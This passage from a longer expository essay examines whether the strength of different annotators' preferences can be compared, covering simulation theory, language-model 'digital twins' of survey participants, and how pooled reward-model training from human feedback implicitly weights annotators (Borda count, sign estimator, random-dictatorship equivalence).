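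Vlaovic (2006) makes a similar argument about desire in *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*, a master's thesis in philosophy. He adopts the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory, which explains desire through the way the brain learns from rewards. If that theory is right and mental states are physical, there is a physical fact about whether Ana's desire is stronger than Ben's. Vlaovic mainly argues that such facts exist, not that we can discover them. Cara was supposed to match Ana in everything observable but feel half as much. On Vlaovic's view, that would be impossible if their brains were also physically the same. Ana's and Ben's brains differ, though, so the developer would still need to know which physical quantity corresponds to the strength of a desire.

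Suppose activity in one reward area rises by 8 scanner units when Ana gets X instead of Y, and by 6 when Ben gets Y instead of X. Ana's resting activity is 100 units and Ben's is 50. The largest rise recorded in that area is 80 units for Ana and 75 for Ben. The table compares the strength of their preferences using three ways of measuring the rise, assuming each time that equal rises mean equally strong preferences.

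| How to measure the rise | Ana | Ben | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the scanner's units | 8 | 6 | 2 | X |
| As a share of resting activity | 8% | 12% | 1 | Y |
| As a share of the person's largest rise | 10% | 8% | 1.9 | X |

Anyone with a scanner could check these figures, but treating any one of them as the strength of a preference is a bridging assumption. Experiments could help to choose between the figures. For example, if a drug halved people's resting activity without changing the rise in scanner units or how strongly they said they felt, that would be evidence against dividing the rise by resting activity. But such an experiment compares each person with herself. To apply its result to Ana and Ben, the developer would have to assume that a link found within each person also holds between people, which the pain studies give her reason to doubt.

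## Simulating another person's preferences

The man with the spare Mozart ticket has no scanner, and his friends would find a questionnaire odd, so he would probably imagine each of them at the concert and give the ticket to whoever seemed to enjoy it most. An estimate made by imagining being someone, or by running a model of that person, is called a simulation-based estimate. People have always made such estimates in their heads, and researchers now also make them by having language models answer questions as a particular person would.

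### Taking on someone else's tastes

Suppose the developer tries this herself. She imagines reading the two answers as Ana, with Ana's curiosity and patience, and feels a pull towards X that she rates 4 on her own scale. Then she imagines reading them as Ben and feels a pull towards Y that she rates 3. These are the same strengths as in the example of Harsanyi's function V, so k is again 2 and X wins.

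Harsanyi called this exercise imaginative empathy. As Vlaovic explains, it is meant to reduce a comparison between two people to a comparison within one person. Both preferences occur in the developer's mind, so she can compare them much as she compares her wish for tea with her wish for sleep.

If the developer hates jokes and Ben loves them, she has to imagine loving them, not simply ask which answer she would like herself. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, connects this requirement to Harsanyi's principle of acceptance, which defines each person's interests by that person's own preferences.

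People cannot take on some traits, even in imagination. Adler (2014), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, revises Harsanyi's method partly for this reason. In one example, an observer born in 1980 has to compare a life in the first century BC with one in the sixteenth century AD. She can't acquire either birth date without becoming somebody else. Adler therefore has the observer feel complete sympathy for each person and ask what she would want for that person's sake. This lets her take their tastes and circumstances into account without pretending to have them.

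Gandjour objects that an observer who leaves out such facts may judge badly, since how serious a disability seems depends partly on the medicine available at the time. A developer who sympathizes with both Ana and Ben, and wants the best for both, also still has to judge whether X would do more for Ana than Y would do for Ben.

### Goldman's defence

In the 1980s, philosophers began to argue for simulation theory, the view that we understand other people mainly by imitating their thinking. The older view, theory-theory, is that we rely on a largely unconscious theory of psychology, with rules such as "people who are thirsty look for water". According to simulation theory, we need much less information because we can use our own minds as a model (*Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

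To predict what Ben will do, the developer pretends to have his beliefs and desires. She feeds them into the system she uses for her own decisions, but takes that system "off-line", so that it produces a prediction instead of an action. The encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* describes these steps and an objection from Daniel Dennett. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on how much physics he knows. Pretending to be Ben may likewise depend on a theory about Ben. But unlike Dennett and the bridge, the developer and Ben may work in the same way. If their minds do work alike, she can predict what he will do without knowing the rules their minds follow.

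In *Simulation and interpersonal utility* (1995), the philosopher Goldman applied this theory to comparisons between people. He claimed that ordinary people compare preferences by simulation and that simulation is a reliable way to do it. *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (Rossi, 2014) separates these two claims. The developer needs the second claim, because the first could be true even if everyone who compares preferences is mistaken.

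### The volume of a feeling

Someone who simulates another person's preferences may be able to tell what that person prefers, but not how strongly. In the same way, if two radios receive the same broadcast, someone who hears only her own can tell which tune the other is playing, but not how loudly.

Suppose everyone's mind turns tastes and circumstances, t, into a response f(t) in the same way, but people differ in the overall volume, g, of their feelings. The strength of person i's preference is then

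$$S_i = g_i\,f(t_i)$$

When the developer imagines being each person, she feeds their tastes into her own mind. The strengths she feels therefore have her own volume, and their ratio is

$$\frac{g_{\text{Dev}}\,f(t_{\text{Ana}})}{g_{\text{Dev}}\,f(t_{\text{Ben}})} = \frac{f(t_{\text{Ana}})}{f(t_{\text{Ben}})}$$

The developer's own volume cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether she feels things more or less strongly than Ana and Ben do. But the real ratio of Ana's and Ben's strengths also includes the ratio of their volumes, and she would imagine 4 to 3 whether or not those volumes are equal. If they are equal, 4 to 3 is correct. If Ben's volume is 1.5 times Ana's, the real ratio is 4 to 4.5, k is about 1.3, and Y wins.

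If the developer leaves Ben's volume out of the traits she takes on, she treats it as equal to Ana's, but to include it she needs some other evidence of what it is. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, makes a similar objection to Harsanyi's extended preferences. He argues that the approach assumes perfect sympathy with everybody involved, and so takes for granted the knowledge of other minds that it was supposed to provide.

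Harsanyi's "conversion ratios" were meant to put everyone's utilities in a common unit. They are the same thing as k, and Gandjour objects that people's own utilities don't determine them.

Even if Ana and Ben generally feel things with the same intensity, the developer can misjudge whose preference is stronger when she imagines being each of them. Imagined feelings are usually weaker than real ones. This doesn't affect the comparison if she weakens both preferences by the same fraction, but she may find it easier to imagine being someone like herself, and so feel more of that person's preference. Suppose Ana's real strength is 3 and Ben's is 4. If the developer feels half of Ana's preference and only a third of Ben's, she will put them at 1.5 and about 1.3 and conclude that Ana cares more. An observer who found Ben more familiar could overestimate his strength relative to Ana's.

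### Whether evolution made us alike

Goldman's defence needs some reason to think that people have similar scales of preference strength. In a passage that *Intraspecific economics* (Schulz, 2025) quotes, he suggested that natural selection has made us "a population of hyper-similar individuals". He admitted that firm scientific evidence for this would be hard to get, but thought that getting it was possible and would strengthen the case for simulation.

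Schulz develops the argument by comparing minds with livers. A liver that works badly shortens life, so natural selection favours livers that work well, and if there is one best way for them to work, everyone's should end up much the same. Humans also share recent ancestors, so even traits that selection doesn't affect tend to be similar. How strongly we want things affects what we do, and therefore our chances of surviving and having children, so evolution may have given everyone the same scale for the strength of their desires, even though we want different things.

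The argument needs more than rough similarity between people. Schulz points out that most leaves on a sugar maple are about 4.5 inches across, but some are 3 inches and others 6. We would call these leaves alike even though some are twice as wide as others. The choice between X and Y changes when k passes 1.5, so a twofold difference between two annotators could easily decide it.

A trait may also work equally well in several different ways. Tibetan highlanders, for example, appear to produce haemoglobin differently from other populations. And selection can act on the overall intensity of someone's feelings only if that intensity affects her behaviour, but by Jevons's argument it doesn't affect her choices.

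Schulz nevertheless thinks that people within one culture may learn similar scales. A culture can teach restraint through Stoic lectures or Buddhist stories, or passion through tales such as the story of Jacob, who tears his clothes in grief and refuses comfort. These stories usually teach useful things as well, so people who adopt a story because it helps them farm may pick up its emotional scale by accident.

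He illustrates this with a computer model. Ten families settle in an area, each with a farming method and a utility scale picked at random from 100 of each. A myth records the method and scale of the family with the best farming method. Children start with their parents' habits and then move towards the myth. Better farmers have more children, while the scales have no effect on anything. After some generations, almost everyone has a similar scale, between 70 and 80 in one run and between 25 and 35 in another. On this account, the developer could compare two neighbours fairly safely, but not two people from different cultures, and PRISM's participants came from 75 countries.

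The model assumes that people can learn scales and shows that, if so, scales can spread in this way. Schulz acknowledges that people may learn only how to express their feelings, not how strongly to feel. He replies that we learn from our culture what to want as well as how to act, so we plausibly also learn how intensely to want it. That is a reasonable guess, but we can check what people want by watching them choose, and we have no similar check on how intensely they want it. If people learn only the expression, people in two cultures could report very different strengths of feeling while feeling the same.

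### Rossi's criticism

Rossi's objection to Waldner's approach also applies to simulation, because both rely on an assumption of similarity that no observation establishes. In his doctoral thesis, *Interpersonal comparisons of utility: The epistemological problem* (2009), he considered two justifications for this assumption, that it best explains what people do and that similarity is innate, and concluded that both fail.

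In the thesis, he also defends what he calls a modest transcendental argument for comparing preferences. This kind of argument moves from something we already do to what we must believe in order to do it. In a later version, as Gandjour describes it, we interpret other people by supposing that they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances, and we can't make sense of what they do without this belief. If we are entitled to interpret people at all, we may also be entitled to the comparisons that rest on the belief.

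The argument is modest because it concerns what we are justified in believing rather than what is true. Rossi says it works only if we accept coherentism, the view that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, without needing a secure foundation. Ruth Weintraub's 1998 objection to Davidson also applies. Interpreting people may force us to give them all the same utility scale, but we can't learn from this how intense their preferences are.

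In 2014 Rossi updated Goldman's claim to fit Goldman's more recent theory of how we attribute mental states. He concluded that a scientifically acceptable solution may be possible under certain conditions. So his criticism is that simulation needs outside support, which nobody has yet provided.

### Imagining and asking

Simulating other people's preferences is useless for comparing their strength if people are bad at imagining what others want. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments that tested this by comparing the accuracy of participants who were told to take another person's perspective with that of participants who were not. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies, and predicting which activities a spouse would enjoy.

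Eyal and colleagues found no consistent sign that taking the other person's perspective made participants more accurate, though most people who heard about the tasks in advance expected it to help. If anything, it made participants slightly less accurate overall, and it sometimes made them more confident. It did make them rely less on their own opinions, but what they used instead was no more accurate. Someone who shares most of her husband's tastes, for example, loses useful information when she stops consulting her own.

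In the last experiment, people who could talk to the other person before predicting that person's views became more accurate, while people who only imagined the other person's perspective did not. Eyal and colleagues concluded that people need new information about someone, rather than a different way of using what they already know.

The experiments show that deliberately trying to imagine someone's point of view isn't a dependable way to get better at judging what they want, even for married couples. A developer therefore can't count on better judgments of what Ana and Ben want just by trying harder to imagine their points of view. The experiments don't rule out that simulation sometimes works, because participants without the instruction may have been simulating anyway.

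Asking also has a limit, because when a wife predicts how much her husband would enjoy an activity, the researcher checks her prediction against her husband's own rating, and his 6 out of 7 may not mean what hers would. The tests of smiles and lies had right answers that didn't depend on anyone's rating scale, but nobody has such an answer for whether one person wants something more than another does.

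### Language models that imitate one person

A language model can take the observer's place. The developer interviews Ana or gives her a long survey, puts the record into the model's prompt, and instructs the model to answer new questions as she would. To test the model, the developer asks Ana the same questions and compares her answers with the model's. Researchers often call this kind of simulation a digital twin.

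*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested AI copies of 1,052 Americans, each based on a conversation of about two hours in which an AI interviewed the person about their life. The copies answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, to measure how consistent their own answers were. They repeated their first answer about 81 per cent of the time, and the copies matched it about 69 per cent of the time, which made the copies 85 per cent as accurate as the participants' own second answers. Copies given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored about 71 per cent on this relative measure.

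A model can therefore learn a good deal about someone from an interview, as Eyal and colleagues' last experiment suggested. The copies' accuracy also differed less between racial and political groups when they used interviews instead of demographic descriptions.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger set of tests, with less encouraging results. The study simulated people with digital twins based on their answers to more than 500 earlier questions. In 19 new studies, the twins' answers were about 75 per cent accurate, but their correlation with the real people's answers was only about 0.2. Twins based only on demographic facts were just as accurate, but their answers correlated less with the real people's.

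Twins can easily have high accuracy but low correlation. Suppose five annotators rate an answer 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and their twins all rate it 70. The average error is only 12 points out of 100, so we could call the twins 88 per cent accurate. But their ratings contain no information about which annotator liked the answer most, which is what the developer needs to know. A correlation of 0.2 means that the twins account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

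Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers usually varied less than people's. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Newer language models may well do better than the ones in these two studies. However, a developer who replaced annotators with twins like these would understand some of the annotators much better than others.

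### Predicting the choice and predicting its strength

A twin that correctly predicts which answer someone picks may be badly wrong about the strength of the preference. Loss of variance makes this likely. Suppose that people on average rate X 10 points above Y. Ana rates it 20 points above, and Ben rates it 30 points below. Their twins start from the average and move only halfway towards the individual:

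$$\text{predicted gap} = \text{average gap} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{person's gap} - \text{average gap})$$

| | Ana's gap in favour of X | Ben's gap in favour of Y | Winner, if points are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own ratings | 20 | 30 | Y |
| Their twins' ratings | 15 | 10 | X |

Both twins pick the right answer, so a test that counted only choices would give them a perfect score. But Ben's twin understates his preference by two thirds, while Ana's understates hers by only a quarter, because Ben's taste is unusual. Adding up the preferences of twins like these would favour the majority even if minorities felt more strongly. The twins would probably also understate the preferences of people they had less information about, since a model with little information about someone tends to predict something close to the average.

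The developer could collect real ratings from some annotators and stretch the twins' ratings until they varied as much as the real ones. In this example, that would restore the right gaps because both twins make the same kind of error. It wouldn't help much if the twins' ratings were hardly related to the individuals' own, because stretching would then exaggerate the mistakes.

To test whether twins predict the strength of preferences, researchers have to compare amounts as well as choices. Park and colleagues came close to this with economic games in which participants decided how to divide money or whether to trust others with it. The twins' behaviour correlated with the participants' at 0.66 after adjusting for people's own inconsistency. These games can show how much someone will give up for a stranger. A more direct test for the developer would have annotators rate the gap between two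 answers, or say what they would pay for the better one, and check whether their twins predict these figures. Success would show only that the twins could predict each person's figures.

### What an exact copy would leave open

If language models improved until the twins made no mistakes, Ana's twin would rate the answers 60 and 40 and Ben's would rate them 60 and 90, just as Ana and Ben do. The twins would also copy any difference in how Ana and Ben use the scale. The developer could have the twins rate grey circles to correct for this, but she would need the same assumptions as with the real Ana and Ben.

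The same applies to payments, votes and any other answers the twins give. An exact copy saves the annotators' time, but it can't provide any evidence about k beyond what their own answers provide.

Suppose instead that Ben's twin is inexact and rates Y at 80 when he rates it at 90. The lower rating may misrepresent how much Ben likes the answer. Or it may reflect his preference accurately but without his habit of using the ends of the scale, which would make it more useful than his own rating for comparing his preferences with other people's. A test of accuracy counts both as errors, so training a twin to score well on such tests would remove any correction of this kind.

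The developer could instead give one model both interviews and ask whose preference is stronger. Like the observer who imagines being each person in turn, the model could put both preferences on a single scale, for example 4 for Ana and 3 for Ben. It has learned from what people write, so its answer probably reflects how people usually make such comparisons. If human judges agree with it, that shows the model has learned their standards. But the model and the judges could all be treating Ana's and Ben's volumes as equal, just as the developer did when she imagined being them.

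To avoid this circularity, a test would need pairs of people for whom we already had good evidence of who feels more strongly, other than their ratings or an observer's impression. The simulation would have to compare them without access to that evidence, and it would have to be possible for it to fail. Taste is a possible case, because variants of a receptor gene are good evidence of who finds the chemical PROP more bitter. A researcher could interview people with different variants about their lives and the food they eat, remove any ratings, and have a model or a human observer judge who would find PROP more bitter.

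If the judgements matched the genes, the observer would have detected a real difference between groups in the strength of a sensation. The researcher could check the size of that difference, as well as its direction, by comparing it with the results of matching tastes to sounds.

Another possible test would use people whose preferences have changed, such as the reader who had an eye operation. A researcher could interview her before and after the operation, build a twin from each interview, and have an observer judge from the twins' answers whether reading had become less unpleasant for her or facts had become more interesting. The researcher could then compare the observer's judgment with her own, though her memory might mislead her.

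Success in either test would make the observer's comparison of Ana and Ben more credible. To rely on that comparison, the developer would still have to assume that an observer who can compare bitterness, or two stages of one woman's life, can also compare how much two strangers care about a chatbot's answer.

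## How pooled human feedback weighs annotators

A developer with no estimate of k can still train a model by collecting choices from many annotators and fitting one reward model to all of them, without asking whose preferences were stronger, as developers commonly do. She makes that comparison implicitly, because the fitting procedure determines how much each person's preferences count.

### One reward model for Ana and Ben

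Suppose half of the annotators are like Ana, who prefers X by 2 of her units, and half are like Ben, who prefers Y by 3 of his. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, X and Y each win half of the choices, and the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores, however strong each preference is.

Total utilities tie only if the exchange rate k is 1.5. On the second pair of answers in the voting example, Ana's preference was 1.5 units and Ben's was 4. Pooled choices also tie on that pair, but total utilities would tie there only if k were about 2.7. No single exchange rate produces both ties. When people's choices are perfectly consistent, pooling only counts how many people prefer each answer in a pair.

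The larger group therefore wins even if its members hardly care. Suppose two annotators each prefer X by 1 unit and a third prefers Y by 10, all in the same units. X wins two thirds of the choices and leads by 0.7 points, although Y is better in total, by 10 units to 2.

Strength of preference has some effect on the pooled result because real annotators are inconsistent, and they pick their favourite more reliably when they care more. In the table, everyone's choices are equally noisy. Ana's gap stays at 2 points in favour of X, while Ben's gap in favour of Y grows.

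| Ben's gap | How often Ben picks Y | Pooled share for X | Y's lead in pooled scores | Y's lead in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 46.4% | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 44.2% | 0.23 | 2 |
| 30 | almost 100% | 44.0% | 0.24 | 14 |

Once Ben is nearly certain to pick Y, caring more makes almost no difference to the scores, because his probability of picking it can't rise much further.

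### Ranking answers by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", something that affects the choice but that the reward model never sees. They proved that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. With n answers, the Borda count of answer a is its average share of wins:

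$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs of answers equally often. Training raises an answer's score if the model predicts too few wins for it, and lowers the score if it predicts too many. The scores stop changing when each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins against every opponent, so the answer that wins most often gets the highest score.

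The answer with the highest Borda count may not have the highest total utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which three equally common types of user judge summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
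| Total utility | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Average share of wins, if choices are consistent | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Medium summaries rank first because they win two-thirds of comparisons against each alternative, though nobody likes them much. If the choices are noisy, as in the original example, medium summaries still rank first, but by a small margin.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show what each annotator contributes to the count. If Ana prefers X to 90 per cent of the possible answers, she contributes 0.9 to X's average. Doubling all her utilities leaves that percentage unchanged, so their scale has no effect. Pooling consistent choices is therefore a kind of normalisation that converts everyone's utilities to percentiles before adding them. Like giving everyone an equal budget of votes, it ignores how much each person cares about the answers overall.

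It also makes the result depend on which other answers are in the dataset. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally common types of user disagree about two answers, and a third answer is neither type's favourite. Raising the third answer's share of the dataset from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the pooled ranking of the first two, although nobody's preferences have changed. The reversal happens even with unlimited data.

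Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose four fifths of users lose 1 unit when the chatbot includes this information and the rest gain 20. The average user gains 3.2 units, but four fifths of the choices favor answers without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

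The example is persuasive because readers know from general knowledge that missing a grant is worse than skipping a paragraph. The choices themselves don't contain this information. Readers would find it harder to compare the stakes in a disagreement about a chatbot's tone. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extreme preferences more weight could be quite dangerous, so pooling's tendency to underweight them may sometimes be an advantage.

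Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling ranks answers in the same order as average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and a mild further condition holds. Pell Grants break the same-distribution condition because people disagree about them far more than about most paragraphs.

### What disagreement hides

Shirali and colleagues explain the gap between pooled scores and average utility by the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, σ. Let d be an annotator's gap between X and Y, and let d̄ be the average gap. If people don't disagree too much, the share of choices that X wins is about

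$$\sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,\mathrm{Var}(d)$$

where Var(d) is the variance of the gaps, and σ″ measures how the curve bends. The first term is the share X would win if everyone had the average gap. The second is the effect of disagreement. When X is ahead on average, the curve bends downwards, so disagreement pulls X's share towards 50 per cent.

If two annotators both prefer X by 1 point, they choose X 73.1 per cent of the time. If one prefers it by 2 points and the other is indifferent, the average is still 1 point, but they choose X only 69.0 per cent of the time. Pooled training then puts X's lead at 0.8 points instead of 1, so an answer that people disagree about looks worse than one with the same average that everybody likes equally.

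To correct for this, the developer needs to know the variance, which she can't work out from anonymous choices. If X wins half the choices, the annotators may all be indifferent, or half may love X and half hate it. Asking each person a second time would distinguish these cases, since indifferent people would often change their answer. Shirali and colleagues therefore propose a correction that pairs each choice with another by the same person.

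Anonymous choices may not even show which answer has the higher average utility. Suppose everyone in one crowd picks X over Y 45 per cent of the time. In another, a third of the people pick X 99.9 per cent of the time and the rest pick it about 17.5 per cent. X wins 45 per cent of the choices in both crowds. But if everyone's choices are equally noisy, Y's average utility is 0.2 points higher in the first crowd, while X's is 1.3 points higher in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to noisy choices.

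Siththaranjan and colleagues respond by training a reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. A developer could use these ranges to find answers on which her annotators' standards conflict, but she couldn't use them to work out whether Ana or Ben cares more.

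### Adding up gaps from unanimous choices

The average can be recovered with enough information about the annotators. Shirali and colleagues give a training method for the case where every type of user judges every pair. The method uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. They also prove that no method that trains the language model directly on people's choices, as theirs does, can use the other pairs and still reliably reach the right result.

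The cases where two people agree can show whose preference is stronger when their preferences conflict. If Ana's gap is 2 points in favour of X and Ben's is 3 points in favour of Y, both pick X with a probability of 0.88 × 0.047, or about 4 per cent, and both pick Y with a probability of 0.12 × 0.95, or about 11 per cent. When they agree, the odds in favour of Y are therefore about 2.7 to 1, the odds the Bradley–Terry model gives for a lead of 1 point. The lead is 3 − 2 because multiplying the odds of two people's choices adds their gaps, which here have opposite signs.

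The developer has to discard about 85 per cent of this pair's data because Ana and Ben usually disagree. Doing so gives her a sum of fitted gaps, which is the right sum only if Ana's and Ben's choices are equally noisy.

Shirali and colleagues made a similar assumption when they analyzed real survey data from 5,101 people, who were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They grouped the people by political leaning and estimated each group's utility for each of the four possible answers. The Borda count ranked first an answer that was only the second or third choice of every group, while average utility ranked "not at all likely" first. But they estimated utility from the share of each group that gave each answer, so a group in which nearly everyone agrees appears to have strong preferences, whether or not its members feel strongly.

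### How the weight of a decisive annotator changes

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the effect of pooling as a set of weights on people. In their main case, each annotator's utility is a sum of features of the answer, such as its length or warmth, multiplied by how much she cares about each feature. Let β be the list of these multipliers. If the differences between paired answers follow a bell curve, pooled training recovers a list proportional to

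$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big], \qquad w(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\big[p\,(1-p)\big]$$

where p is the probability that she picks the first answer in a pair. The weight w is the average variance of her choices. It is 0.25 for someone who tosses a coin every time and close to zero for someone who is almost always certain. On a pair where Ana picks her favourite 88 per cent of the time and Ben picks his 95 per cent of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.10 for her and 0.05 for him.

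Aouad and colleagues conclude that, in the limit, pooling ignores the people who care most. Their formula implies a milder conclusion, because a person's influence is her weight multiplied by her strength. Suppose one annotator's gaps are typically about 1 point and another's about 10. The second has about a fifth of the first's weight but ten times her strength, so she has 1.9 times the influence. A third annotator, with gaps of 100 points, has less than 2 per cent more influence than the second.

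Once people are very decisive, everyone has nearly the same influence. In this setting, pooling comes close to dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation and adding up the results. Whitfill and Slocum deliberately divided payments by their standard deviation for a single developer's preference, whereas pooling does this across people without anyone choosing it.

Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with one that only counts how many choices the scores get wrong. The usual method fits the scores to the size of each majority, whereas theirs, the sign estimator, fits them only to which option the majority chose. They proved that its ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric. For example, if five annotators' preferences for X are −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 points, the average is 1 and three of the five prefer X, so the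 majority and the average agree.

Symmetry rules out a majority with mild preferences facing a minority with strong ones, which was the difficulty with the Pell Grants. Symmetry also depends on the units. If the annotator at −3 really feels everything four times as strongly, her gap becomes −12 and the average gap falls to −0.8. Y then has the higher average utility, although three of the five annotators still pick X. A developer can assume symmetry only after putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, so the assumption can't provide that scale.

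To test the method, Aouad and colleagues used 200 digital twins of real people and 43,834 pairs of answers. A language model estimated how likely each person was to prefer each answer, and they fitted a utility function to each person's probabilities. They then tried to recover the average of these functions from simulated choices. The error fell from about 63 degrees with ordinary pooled training to 41 with the sign estimator, where 0 degrees is a perfect match in direction and 90 is no relation. The share of pairs on which the estimate and the average disagreed about the better answer fell from about 12 per cent to 8.

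The improvement is substantial, especially since the simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. But the test can't show whether the method weighs people correctly, because the target was an average of functions fitted to each person separately, as in Echenique and colleagues' test of response times.

### Following a randomly chosen annotator

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure how much an annotator gains from a model compared with a coin toss between the two answers. If her gap in favour of X is d and the model gives X with probability P, her expected gain on that pair is d(P − ½). They prove that pooled training gives every annotator the same expected gain as a much simpler procedure, which draws one annotator at random for each query and follows her choice.

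The proof also assumes that utilities are weighted sums of features. Let α be the list of differences between two answers' features. Pooled training settles when, for every feature,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_{\text{model}}\;\alpha\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[P_{\text{annotators}}\;\alpha\big]$$

where P_annotators is the share of annotators' choices that the first answer wins. An annotator's total gain depends on the model only through the left-hand side, because her gap on each pair is a weighted sum of the entries in α. We can therefore replace the model's probabilities with the annotators' shares without changing her gain. Those shares are exactly the probabilities we get by drawing an annotator at random.

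With Ana's gap at 2 and Ben's at 3, the pooled model gives X 46.4 per cent of the time. Choosing one of them at random to answer gives the same figure, which is halfway between Ana's 88.1 per cent and Ben's 4.7 per cent. Either way, Ana's expected gain is 2 × (0.464 − 0.5), or about −0.07, and Ben's is 0.11. With many pairs, the model may give an answer more or less often than a random annotator would pick it, but these differences cancel out for each person over all the queries.

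The result requires the queries in training to resemble those the model receives in use. It also assumes that the model picks each answer with the probability given by the scores. If a developer trained the model strongly for the highest score, it would nearly always give Y here, and Ana would lose the 46.4 per cent of cases in which she got X.

The draw can favour some annotators over others. An annotator who supplies twice as many judgements as another is twice as likely to be followed, and someone who judges most of the medical prompts has most of the influence over medical answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers already set these weights implicitly when they decide who labels the data. If everyone's choices are consistent and each person's share of the judgements is the same on every query, pooling becomes what economists call a random dictatorship.

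### Four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their analysis to four datasets of people's choices. In one, people decided which of two patients should get a kidney, based on facts such as years of life gained and years spent waiting. In another, 19 people with a stake in 412 Food Rescue, a charity that distributes donated food, chose between possible recipients. The third came from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a car should spare in an accident. The fourth was Community Alignment, in which people chose between chatbots' answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues used the 2,387 annotators who had given at least 20 responses, and reduced the answers to 15 features.

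A utility function was fitted to each person's choices, and these functions were added with equal weights. The table shows how evenly people split on an average pair of options, and how much of the greatest possible total utility is lost by following a randomly chosen person's preferences.

| Dataset | Average split between majority and minority | Share of total utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83 to 17 | 15.7% |
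| Community Alignment | 80 to 20 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 76 to 24 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | about 70 to 30 | 41.8% |

The losses are well short of the worst case, in which a random dictatorship can lose nearly everything. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute this to the kind of disagreement they found. In Moral Machine and Community Alignment, people often disagreed about the direction of a preference, for example whether a feature makes an answer better or worse. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about the direction but differed in how strong their preferences were.

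The fitted magnitudes come from each person's own choices, so by themselves they don't show that some people care more than others. A large number for years of life gained may mean that someone gives them more weight than waiting time, or just that all her choices are more consistent.

| | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dan | 1 | 2 |

All three agree that both features count in a patient's favour. Ana and Ben trade the two features off in the same way, so they favour the same patient in every pair, though Ben wavers more. Dan makes a different trade-off and will often favour the other patient. Wojtowicz and colleagues chart the distributions one feature at a time, which can't distinguish Ben's greater wavering from Dan's different trade-off, since Ben and Dan have the same number for years of life. Differences in trade-offs may also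 explain why people split more evenly over food than over chatbots' answers, even though they mostly agreed on direction.

Neither kind of difference shows that Ana cares more than Ben about who gets the kidney, because Ben may waver for reasons unrelated to how much he cares.

The fitting method affects the magnitudes too. If someone's choices never contradict the model, larger numbers always fit those choices better, and only a penalty on large numbers keeps the estimates finite. The penalty has less effect the more choices a person has made. Someone who answered hundreds of questions about kidneys can therefore end up with larger numbers than an equally consistent person who answered 45 about food.

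Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested how well the functions predicted choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 87.8 per cent of the time for kidneys, but only 60.1 per cent of the time for a sample of Moral Machine users, where they were also badly overconfident. On a score that penalises confident mistakes, where lower is better, the Moral Machine predictions got 1.01, while always predicting 50 per cent would have got 0.69. The fitted magnitudes for this sample clearly exaggerate how reliably people choose, so they would be a poor measure of preference strength even if everyone's choices were equally noisy.

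### Where the proofs assume comparable utilities

Some of these results hold for any value of k. The Borda count depends only on the share of choices each answer wins. A person's expected gain is also the same under pooled training as under a random draw of annotators, whatever units we measure it in.

The claim that pooling gets the wrong result is different because it requires a standard for the right result. All four works use average utility as that standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that utilities are on a common scale. The other three give everyone the same amount of noise, which in effect treats equally consistent choices as equally strong preferences. The theorems are sound if utilities can be compared in these ways, but they are not evidence that they can be.

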